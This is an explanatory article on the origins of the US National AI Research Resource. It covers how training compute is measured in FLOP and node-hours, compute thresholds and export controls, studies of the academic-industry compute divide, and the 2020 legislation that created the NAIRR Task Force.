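# The National AI Research Resource and the origins of US compute policy

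## What compute is and the two ways governments use it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States government project for sharing computing power, data, software and training with researchers and students who would otherwise lack them. Congress ordered the planning for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. A federal advisory committee, the NAIRR Task Force, planned how it should run from June 2021 to January 2023. The committee's twelve members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. The task force's final plan was *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). A year later the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, opened a pilot version of the resource.

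While the planning went on, other parts of the government began to regulate the same kind of computing power. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest AI projects to the government. People who work on AI policy use the word "compute" for the computing power that goes into building or running AI systems, treated as something one can count, buy and allocate.

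### What training a model consumes

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters, which determine how the model turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the output is useless. Training consists of running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

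A language model's training examples are made up of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token requires a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how the parameters should change. Both passes consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of FLOP.

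A simple approximation links that total to the model and its data. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so it costs 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) includes this approximation in its guidelines on the European Union's AI Act. One of its worked examples is an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The approximation leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, but the loss is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, checked it against Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B. The approximation gave 3.8 × 10^25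 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to compute without knowing the amount of training data. Another model in the Commission's list has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the first, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 times as much compute. This matters for the history of American policy because the task force described its most powerful planned machine by the size of the model it could train, a trillion parameters, whereas the later rules count operations.

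OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used about ten times as much data and put the doubling time closer to six months. Even at the slower rate, compute has grown far faster than chips have improved, so most of the growth has come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

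### Why compute is easier to count than data or talent

A model also depends on data, algorithms and the people who develop it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares these inputs and finds compute the easiest to govern, mainly because it is physical. Chips can be counted, their speed and memory size are published, and one company manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. Large installations are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres that hold such clusters can cover several football fields.

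Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that computing time used by one person is unavailable to anyone else. Many people can use the same data or algorithm at once. Once a data set or paper is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot take it back. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

The number of training tokens is as definite as the number of chips, and the formula above depends on it, but it is hard to obtain and check. Developers tend to treat the size of their data sets and the design of their models as trade secrets, and Erben and colleagues judge that they are less protective of information about hardware use. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing the model.

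Talent is even harder to measure and control. Governments can count researchers or their citations, but citation counts differ between fields and favour older researchers. Monitoring or restricting individual researchers would also raise concerns about privacy and freedom of association.

Governments can learn only so much about AI by tracking compute. An inspector who finds a data centre still does not know which models its machines are training, or whether they are doing AI work at all. Only the operator's records can show this, and asking for them raises privacy questions.

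### From machine time to operations

Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed them to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation many times at once, as does training a model. Manufacturers rate a GPU's speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The industry often writes this rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the unit for an amount of computation.

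Research computing centres usually ration machine time. Their unit is the node-hour: one server, or node, for one hour. The task force planned in hours on nodes with four GPUs, tens of millions of them a year. To get from such hours to FLOP one multiplies:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved

NVIDIA introduced the A100 GPU in 2020, and server makers sold it in machines with four or eight GPUs. NVIDIA gives its peak speed as 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training. In an hour (3,600 seconds) at that speed, a node with four A100s would perform 4 × 3,600 × 312 trillion operations, or about 4.5 × 10^18.

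Training runs don't reach that peak because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends assuming 30% of the peak for large language models and 40% for other networks. At 30%, the node-hour yields about 1.35 × 10^18 FLOP.

That answer is uncertain, because Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak as the normal range for language models, which would put the node-hour between 0.9 and 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The number format matters more. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the A100's peak is 19.5 trillion FLOP per second, a sixteenth of the 16-bit figure, so the same machine would perform a sixteenth of the operations in an hour if it reached the same share of its peak. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally whatever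 the format, so a developer who switches to shorter numbers can report more FLOP without renting more machines.

Converting node-hours into operations requires knowing the chip, the number format and the share of peak speed achieved. With the assumptions above, the 10^26 operations that triggered a report under the October 2023 order correspond to about 74 million node-hours. The Commission gives a much smaller example, an image generator that took 200,000 hours on single A100s, or 50,000 hours on four-GPU nodes. It estimates the total at about 10^23 FLOP, using a rounder figure for peak speed and assuming 50% of that peak.

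The total also depends on which operations are counted. The Commission's rules leave out failed experiments and tests of the finished model. But if a developer uses one model to generate 100 private text samples and trains another on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The rules allow the estimate to be off by up to 30% in either direction.

Both ways of estimating compute, from the model's design and from machine time, are older than any of these laws. Epoch AI credits them to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*.

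### Capacity and capability

A million node-hours is enough to give a thousand researchers a thousand hours each, or to run a single model on a thousand nodes for about six weeks. The second use is possible only if the thousand nodes are free at the same time and a fast network connects them. Planners of research computers therefore distinguish capacity, the ability to serve many users, from capability, the ability to run one very large job.

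The NAIRR Task Force wanted both capacity and capability. Most of its plan concerns capacity, with a mix of public machines and commercial cloud services for many users. For capability, it asked for at least one supercomputer that could train the largest models of the day. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, so total hours are not enough to tell whether a university group could build a model comparable to a leading company's.

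### Sharing compute and drawing lines with it

Governments use compute in two ways that have little in common beyond the chips. The first, access policy, gives researchers compute they could not otherwise obtain. Examples are NAIRR in the United States, the AI Research Resource in Britain, and the shared supercomputers that the European Union runs through EuroHPC. A government can build public machines or rent time from commercial cloud providers. Renting is quicker because the companies already have the machines and the staff, but it strengthens the few companies that dominate the market, which outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

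A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Governments treat the size of a training run as a sign of what the resulting model might be able to do, and require more of the developers with the largest runs. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the Commission, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents.

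The argument for using compute as such a sign rests on scaling laws, which describe how basic measures of a model's performance improve steadily as its size, data and compute increase. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Because large training runs are expensive, the duty falls on companies that can afford to comply.

However, training compute is only a rough sign of a model's ability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time. Some newer models also gain much of their ability from compute they use while answering, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Erben and colleagues accept both points but still recommend thresholds, only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer attention. They know of no better measure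 that is available before release.

Export controls also restrict compute, but they apply to the hardware. The US rules of October 2022 depend on a chip's properties and destination, so a buyer in China may face a ban even if it has never trained a model.

The two uses require different knowledge. Officials who allocate compute must estimate how many people want it and for how long, and time given to one project is unavailable to others. Officials who set a threshold do not need to own chips, but they need a reason to think that models above the threshold differ from models below it, and a way of counting compute that developers cannot easily dodge.

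The units differ for the same reason. Hours suit a computing centre because it can schedule them. They would make a bad legal threshold because chips keep getting faster. By Epoch AI's figures, the typical GPU in research papers was about forty times as fast in 2021 as in 2012, measured on 32-bit numbers. A threshold in hours would have loosened as chips improved, because a training run of the same size would have taken fewer hours and could have dropped below it.

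### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

- **2018:** OpenAI publishes *AI and Compute*, which sizes AI models by their total training operations.
- **January 2021:** The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act becomes law and provides for the NAIRR Task Force.
- **March 2021:** The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, delivers its final report.
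- **June 2021:** The White House and NSF launch the task force.
- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **January 2023:** The task force publishes its final plan.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for very large training runs and computing clusters.
- **January 2024:** NSF opens the NAIRR pilot.
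- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Order 14110.
- **August 2026:** The date arrives from which the European Commission may fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

The task force finished nine months before President Biden signed his order, and both dealt with large-scale AI computing. Given that timing, the effort to share compute could have supplied the words and data for the rules that used the amount of compute to decide who must report. But OpenAI had been counting training operations since 2018, three years before the task force first met, and the officials who wrote the export controls had their own reasons to measure chips.

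## The evidence that university researchers lacked compute

The case for a national research resource starts from the claim that university researchers cannot get enough compute to do modern AI research. People who study the gap in compute between universities and companies call it the "compute divide". Since 2018 they have tried to document it by measuring the largest training runs, counting who publishes and who builds large models, and asking scientists which machines they can use. They agree that the gap exists, but they agree much less on whether it holds back most university research.

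### The growth of the largest training runs

Much of the later work on the divide cites the growth figures in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The company picked well-known AI systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate. It calculated compute from the model's design where possible and otherwise from machine time, usually assuming the hardware ran at a third of its peak speed.

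Both methods worked for AlexNet, an image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its developers trained it on two GPUs for five to six days. The first method gave about 4.7 × 10^17 operations and the second about 5 × 10^17. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used about 300,000 times as many. If compute had kept doubling every two years, as it did before 2012, the increase would have been only sevenfold.

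OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend that steep. But it chose systems because they were large, so the trend doesn't show what a typical researcher used or needed, in a university or elsewhere. OpenAI also noted that important results were still coming from modest amounts of compute. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

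In an addendum, OpenAI extended its counts of training operations back to 1959 and argued that governments should consider giving universities more money for AI research because some kinds of it were becoming more expensive. The company had already made that case to Congress. In a proposal to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, it had also called for dedicated computing clusters where universities and companies could together test the safety of AI systems. OpenAI published the addendum before Congress ordered any planning for NAIRR.

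### Who publishes, and who builds the largest models

The first large study of the divide itself, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), used 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. It treated AlexNet's win in 2012 as a turning point. The win surprised the field by showing how well GPUs could train neural networks, and it made this approach, known as deep learning, the dominant method in AI.

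Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering that deep learning had hardly affected. Ahmed and Wahed used those 47 to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the breakthrough. They fitted the prediction to the years before 2012 and compared it with the number of papers published afterwards.

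| Group | Average papers per conference per year | Difference from the prediction at AI conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | no significant change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | no significant change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 |

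The averages cover all 57 conferences and all twenty years, so they are only a guide to scale. A minus sign means that a group published less than predicted, not necessarily less than before.

Ahmed and Wahed checked the result in several ways. The effect disappeared, as it should, both when they moved the date of the breakthrough to 2009 and when they replaced the AI conferences with software engineering ones. With a different university ranking, the top 50's gain fell to 19 papers and the lowest group's loss was no longer significant, but universities ranked 201–300 still lost about 15 papers. It seems well established that AI publishing became more concentrated after 2012, at least at the most prestigious conferences.

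The evidence that compute caused this divergence is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed had no data on the machines that any institution owned, so they relied on OpenAI's estimate of the compute used to train each year's best-known models, which is the same for every university and company. After 2012, company publications rose with this estimate and those of lower-ranked universities fell behind. But anything else that grew in those years would show a similar pattern. Companies were also collecting huge private data sets and hiring academics, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018.

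Their second piece of evidence is the wording of abstracts at AAAI, one of the ten AI conferences, from 2012 to 2018. Companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about the cost of computation and older methods, such as support vector machines. A shortage of compute would explain this pattern, but so would a shortage of people trained in deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence to compute only "in part", but they conclude that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud", an idea that computer scientists were already promoting.

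Companies collaborated with universities as well as displacing them. Their joint papers with universities rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers they wrote alone rose by 8. Of the 41 additional joint papers, 26 had an author from a top-50 university. Some of the gain at the best universities may therefore have come from working with companies that had the computing hardware.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of models in a database of 650 notable ones that had used the most compute compared with others of their time. Universities built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers were responsible for 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone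 built one.

Universities' share of models could have fallen simply because companies built many more. The choice of which models to count could also favour companies, whose products reach more users. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to correct for this by leaving out models that counted as notable only because many people used them.

The largest language model from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learns from protein sequences rather than text. Although the team had access to government supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, training the model took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

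Besiroglu and colleagues give several reasons besides money for the compute divide between academia and industry. Large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and much academic work is done by one or two PhD students. Several leading AI companies also run the biggest cloud services, so they already have the data centres. And academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute, so the divide partly reflects what they choose to work on.

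Many university researchers adapted by studying models that companies had released, such as Google's language model BERT. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the number of papers that studied BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. This approach depends on companies continuing to publish their models, and Besiroglu and colleagues worried that they would not. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, all-academic teams had released their code about 81% of the time. The estimated rate for all-company teams was about 32 percentage points lower.

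Their main concern was therefore that fewer outsiders could check the most influential models. They wanted public compute to go first to research that companies neglect, such as safety and the inner workings of large models. They also recommended structured access, in which researchers use a company's model through a controlled interface without receiving the model, and suggested that NAIRR could set the standard terms. Structured access lets researchers examine models that no university could afford to train.

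### What academics could run

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked researchers what compute they had, which neither earlier study had done. Their April 2024 survey drew answers from 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries, about 60% of them PhD students. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and sometimes for weeks. Only 10% had access to NVIDIA's H100, then the newest GPU for data centres.

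By the previous section's conversion, four A100s running for a week would perform about 2.3 × 10^20 operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released later that year, took roughly 180,000 times as many.

Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud services. Khandelwal and colleagues think this is rational, because buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, whereas reserving a comparable one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Universities therefore ran their own machines, but most respondents weren't satisfied with them, and two thirds rated their cluster three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

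For 41%, the university's cluster could not run one job across several servers. This is a shortage of capability as well as capacity, because such a cluster cannot train a model too big for a single server, even when it is empty. One respondent put the limit at about 7 billion parameters.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such machines would take to train Pythia, a family of language models whose developers had published the full training recipe. They timed a few training steps on each machine and extrapolated to the whole run. Pythia's developers had trained the one-billion-parameter version in three days on 64 GPUs. Four A100s would take 41 days with standard settings, or 18 days with the best combination of memory-saving and other techniques, which is less than half the GPU time of the original run. So some projects that academics assumed were out of reach were possible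 on the machines they had. The 6.9-billion-parameter version was still impractical, since it would have taken 170 days on four A100s.

Under standard settings, the GPUs ran at about a sixth of their advertised peak speed, so estimates based on that speed were too optimistic by a factor of six. This is below the 20% to 60% of peak that Erben and colleagues treat as normal for language models. Academics may therefore get less work out of an hour on a GPU than a company that employs engineers to tune the software would get from the same GPU.

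The survey describes an ordinary academic's situation more closely than any of the other studies, but it is small. It recruited respondents through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth, and people with complaints about their cluster may have been more likely to reply. It had no company respondents, so it can't show how large the gap with companies was. Besiroglu and colleagues compared papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and found that teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. They give the number of papers in this comparison as 2,333 in one place and 519 in another, and could estimate training compute for only 109.

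### Compute or people

A shortage of compute matters for policy only to the extent that it changes what researchers do. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) asked researchers about this in *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) reported the results in more detail in *Resource Democratization*.

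The team collected about 27,000 email addresses of researchers at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added nearly 4,000 people who worked on AI in industry. In the summer of 2022, 410 people completed the questionnaire and another 123 answered part of it. Two thirds of those who completed it were academics.

Of the respondents, 90% said that talent, knowledge or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings are limited evidence of a shortage, because a resource can be essential without being scarce. The next question is more useful because it asked what respondents would spend money on first if the budget for their current project doubled. About half would hire researchers or engineers, roughly a fifth would buy compute,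 and a similar share would collect or clean data.

The respondents had also changed their plans more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, and they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had revised a project at least sometimes because they lacked compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

CSET found that academics had spent much less money than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project but reported about as many GPU-hours. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the future. CSET also reported that most academics did not regard compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

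The survey has several limitations. If the team wrote to everyone on its list, fewer than 2% replied. The academics on the list had all published at leading venues, so the survey missed anyone whom a lack of compute had kept from publishing there, the group that most concerned Ahmed and Wahed. GPU-hours don't account for differences between chips, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower ones. The survey was also done before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew far more researchers to large language models. Outsiders cannot re-analyse the answers, because CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online archive of the project, contains the questions and code but not the individual replies, which research-ethics rules kept private.

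Researchers also adjust their projects to the compute they have. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who does this for years will report few abandoned projects, and no survey of past projects can count the ones that nobody considered. However, the same respondent thought areas that need little compute held several lifetimes of work. If that is right, the shortage harms science less than the gap in hardware suggests.

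The more GPU-hours survey respondents had used, the more they worried about not having enough, and academics at the top of the range worried most. Gelles and colleagues warned that a programme offering public compute to everyone might widen the gap among academics, because heavy users would be the first to ask for it and the best prepared to use it. This is an inference, since no such programme existed when they ran the survey.

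Musser, the CSET report's lead author, later argued in The Hill that governments should help universities and companies find talent, and that policy should not be based on the needs of a few "anomalous" language models. By contrast, *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares compute to oil and steel because it is scarce, controllable and useful to both the economy and the military. The paper acknowledges that others regard compute as just one input among many.

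Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the policy. Training or testing the largest models requires a great deal of compute, however talented the researchers are, and few university groups could do it. If the purpose is to help most AI researchers with their existing work, the survey suggests that money for staff would often be more useful than compute. When CSET asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. One respondent wanted taxes to pay for "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware". Compute was still the second most popular choice, and a grant can pay for it too.

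None of these surveys includes an estimate of how many hours a national resource would have to supply.

### What governments knew about their own compute

Governments that wanted to close the gap did not know how much compute they already had. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that many countries had published AI strategies without checking whether they had the hardware and software to carry them out.

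In the first version of its paper, in February 2023, the OECD wrote that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. By June it had changed this to say that no country had "sufficient data". The second wording is easier to defend, since governments do know about the supercomputers they pay for. But they had no agreed way to count other machines, or to separate those used for AI from those used for other work. The OECD recommended common standards for collecting the data and better information on how much compute AI systems need. In a separate article, it wrote that many governments did not know what compute they had or needed.

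The OECD's summary describes the compute needed to train a model as a number of operations but gives the unit as operations per second, which measures speed. A government that confused total operations with speed could not tell whether it needed faster machines or more time on the ones it had.

Some of the people who worked on the blueprint also studied the compute divide. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, contributed to the blueprint and co-wrote *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom OpenAI had thanked for help with its 2018 analysis, co-chaired the expert group. Another co-chair came from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that governments would buy if they followed the advice. Lynne Parker of the US administration and Manish Parashar of the NSF also contributed, so the American officials concerned with research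 computing knew of this work. The OECD wanted national statistics for planning supply and did not propose that companies report individual training runs.

The data has improved only partly since then. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) found that few leaders had the right information about their countries' compute, a year after the institute had published its own international comparison. According to The Living Library, the OECD later worked with Oxford researchers on a method for estimating where the world's public cloud compute for AI is located. The method covers only machines that companies rent out, so it omits AI developers' private clusters and universities' own servers. Even a perfect count of a country's cloud compute would reveal little about the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, because most of them had no money to rent any.

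## The campaign for a national research cloud and the 2020 statute

American computer scientists were asking the federal government to narrow the compute divide before most of these studies appeared. Their campaign ran from 2018 to 2020 and ended with a short section of a defence law that required the planning of NAIRR.

### The research roadmap of 2019

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association, promotes long-term research agendas for computer science. In 2018 it asked the leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, to draw up a twenty-year plan for AI research. Between November 2018 and January 2019, 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners took part in three workshops. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman,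 2019) came out of this work in August 2019.

Their main proposal was a "National AI Infrastructure" made up of shared research platforms, open competitions, national research centres and "living laboratories" such as hospitals and schools equipped for AI experiments. The centres would have ten years of funding to support about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students.

Compute had a modest place in this plan. Gil and Selman listed computing and storage as parts of the shared platforms, alongside data, software, robots and instrumented homes. They wrote that many areas of AI were "starving for appropriate data", and their examples of successful sharing were mostly data sets, including ImageNet, the image collection behind AlexNet's success. They also insisted that the new infrastructure should not take money from existing research grants. CSET's respondents later chose grants more often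 than any other form of help.

### Stanford's call for a research cloud

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and one of the workshop leaders, directed Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) with John Etchemendy, a former provost. In October 2019 they published *We Need a National Vision for AI*, in which they asked the government to spend at least $120 billion on AI over ten years. The essay mentioned a "National Research Cloud" in only one sentence.

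The leaders of 22 universities agreed to sign a letter to President Trump and Congress devoted entirely to the cloud. The letter, Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud*, puts the list price of training a leading language model on a commercial cloud at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The universities wanted free or heavily discounted computing for academic and public-interest researchers, expert staff to help them use it, and better access to government data. They suggested housing the machines at national laboratories, renting them from commercial cloud companies, or both. A task force with co-chairs from universities and government would have six months to "identify and prioritize computational needs" and write a plan.

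Accounts differ on whether the universities sent the letter. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that they sent it in 2019. But in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), Li and Etchemendy wrote that March that they had held it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. Their own account is more likely to be right. They repeated the call in their own names, adding that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train its chatbot Meena. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy said that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had "no way" to do such research.

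The campaigners measured the problem in dollars. Prices show who can afford compute, but they vary by seller and go out of date quickly. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, brought OpenAI's count of operations into the debate. In CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, he cited the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs to explain why universities were falling behind. He expected compute to become as important to national competitiveness as talent or data, and noted that China and the European Union were already planning around it. He used the figure to argue for public spending, and did not suggest that the government should monitor the companies responsible for the growth.

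### From two bills to a defence law

On 4 June 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House as H.R. 7096. Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced the same bill in the Senate as S. 3890. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended a pilot of such a resource that spring. Eshoo described the aim as "pooling data, compute power, and educational resources", according to Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020).

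Supporters still called the project a research cloud, but the bills do not use the word "cloud". The drafters wrote "resource", which left open whether the government would build computers or rent them.

By the end of June, more than 20 organisations had endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat, they included Stanford, Ohio State University, Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI, as well as Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The four companies sold cloud services or chips, so a publicly funded research cloud could have brought them business. The endorsements show broad support for the proposal, but they are weak evidence that universities needed it.

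Neither bill got out of committee. The House bill died there (LegiScan, *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, 2020), and the last action listed for the Senate bill is its referral on the day it was introduced (ProPublica, *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, 2020). Congress instead put the proposal into the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy for the armed forces. Members often attach other measures to this act because Congress reliably passes it. The 2021 version became law on 1 January 2021, and section 5106 of its Division E, the National AI Initiative Act, set up the task force.

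Both groups of campaigners later claimed some of the credit. Stanford HAI wrote on another page, *National Research Cloud*, that it had led efforts with the 22 universities and a group of lawmakers throughout 2020. In *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, a post on the CCC's blog, Wright (2021) claimed "significant input" to the drafting of the wider act.

For section 5106, Stanford's claim is easier to support than the CCC's. Li and Etchemendy had asked for a task force, and the bills appeared ten weeks after they repeated the request. The CCC's influence is more plausible elsewhere in the act, which provided for a network of AI research institutes resembling Gil and Selman's national centres, although the awards last five years, with possible extensions, rather than ten. The legal definition of NAIRR also has a counterpart to "AI-ready", a phrase Gil and Selman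 used for shared resources, but this is weak evidence of influence.

### What changed between the bills and the law

Congress kept the definition of the resource, the size of the task force and the required contents of its plan almost word for word. It changed the timetable and some of the people involved.

| Provision | Bills of June 2020 | Section 5106 |
|---|---|---|
| Government seats | Any part of the federal government | Agencies on the committee that coordinates federal AI programmes |
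| Interim report | 6 months after the members' appointment | 12 months after |
| Final report | 3 months after the interim report | 6 months after |
| Bodies to consult | Included the research agencies DARPA and IARPA | Drops both; adds the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice, Homeland Security and Health departments, and civil and disability rights groups |
| Rights to assess | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
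| Staff | Federal employees on loan, plus outside hires | Federal employees on loan only |

DARPA funds research for the Defense Department, and IARPA does so for the intelligence agencies. Dropping them had limited effect because the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence were both on the final list. The additions required the task force to hear from law enforcement and from groups that might object to how the government used its data.

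The 2020 statute gave the task force eighteen months to finish its work, up from nine in the bills. On the bills' schedule, a task force appointed in June 2021 would have finished by March 2022, before the government restricted chip exports and before ChatGPT appeared. The task force published its final plan in January 2023, after both events.

### Section 5106 step by step

Section 5106 is now part of the U.S. Code under the heading *National AI Research Resource Task Force*. Congress told the director of the NSF, in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), to create a task force that would investigate whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. In principle the members could have advised against creating the resource, but they would still have had to propose a roadmap for it.

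The definition of the resource has three parts:

- a system that gives researchers and students "across scientific fields and disciplines" access to "compute resources";
- publicly available, AI-ready data sets in the same place as the machines, which saves users from moving large amounts of data;
- a research environment with educational tools and user support.

The intended users include researchers outside AI, so a biologist or historian who needed compute could qualify. The definition covers less data than the Stanford campaign had wanted. Li and Etchemendy's main examples were health records held by Medicare and the Veterans Administration. On a plain reading, the definition excludes these records because they are not publicly available, although the task force also had to study the barriers to using government data.

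The directors of OSTP and the NSF, or their deputies, chaired the task force and chose its other ten members, two from government and eight from outside, from among technical experts. The government had more control than the universities' letter had proposed, because no academic shared the chair. Li became one of the university members, and the members from private organisations included Andrew Moore of Google and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. At least three of the eight outside members therefore came from organisations that had backed the bill.

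Congress required nine things in the plan:

1. goals and measures of success;
2. a plan for ownership and administration, including which agency would be responsible;
3. a model of governance, including how to allocate resources;
4. the capabilities needed for a "shared computing infrastructure";
5. barriers to the use of government data, and ways to remove them;
6. security requirements and a framework for managing access controls;
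7. requirements for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
8. a plan for sustaining the resource with federal money and private partners;
9. the roles of federal agencies, and milestones.

Most of these concern administration. In the section, "ownership" means responsibility for running, developing and staffing the resource. An agency could therefore "own" the resource while renting every machine from a cloud company, so the task force was free to choose any of the arrangements in the universities' letter.

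Congress mentioned compute by name only in the fourth item of the statute's list, as one of seven capabilities. The others are scalability, secure access, data specialists, curated data, educational tools and a web portal. Congress left the amount of compute to the task force.

The sixth item comes closest in the section to restricting who can use compute. It covers access controls, the rules and technical checks that determine who can log in to a system and what they can reach once inside. Congress also asked for an assessment of the security needs of the research itself, which gave the task force a reason to consider dangerous projects as well as stolen passwords. The clause applies only to the national resource, so it would not affect a company that trained a model on its own machines.

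### Compute in the rest of the act

In Section 5106, Congress called what it was offering "compute resources", "computing resources" and "shared computing infrastructure". The NSF's June 2021 announcement of the task force, which Wright reproduced, used "computational resources". None of these terms has a definition or a unit.

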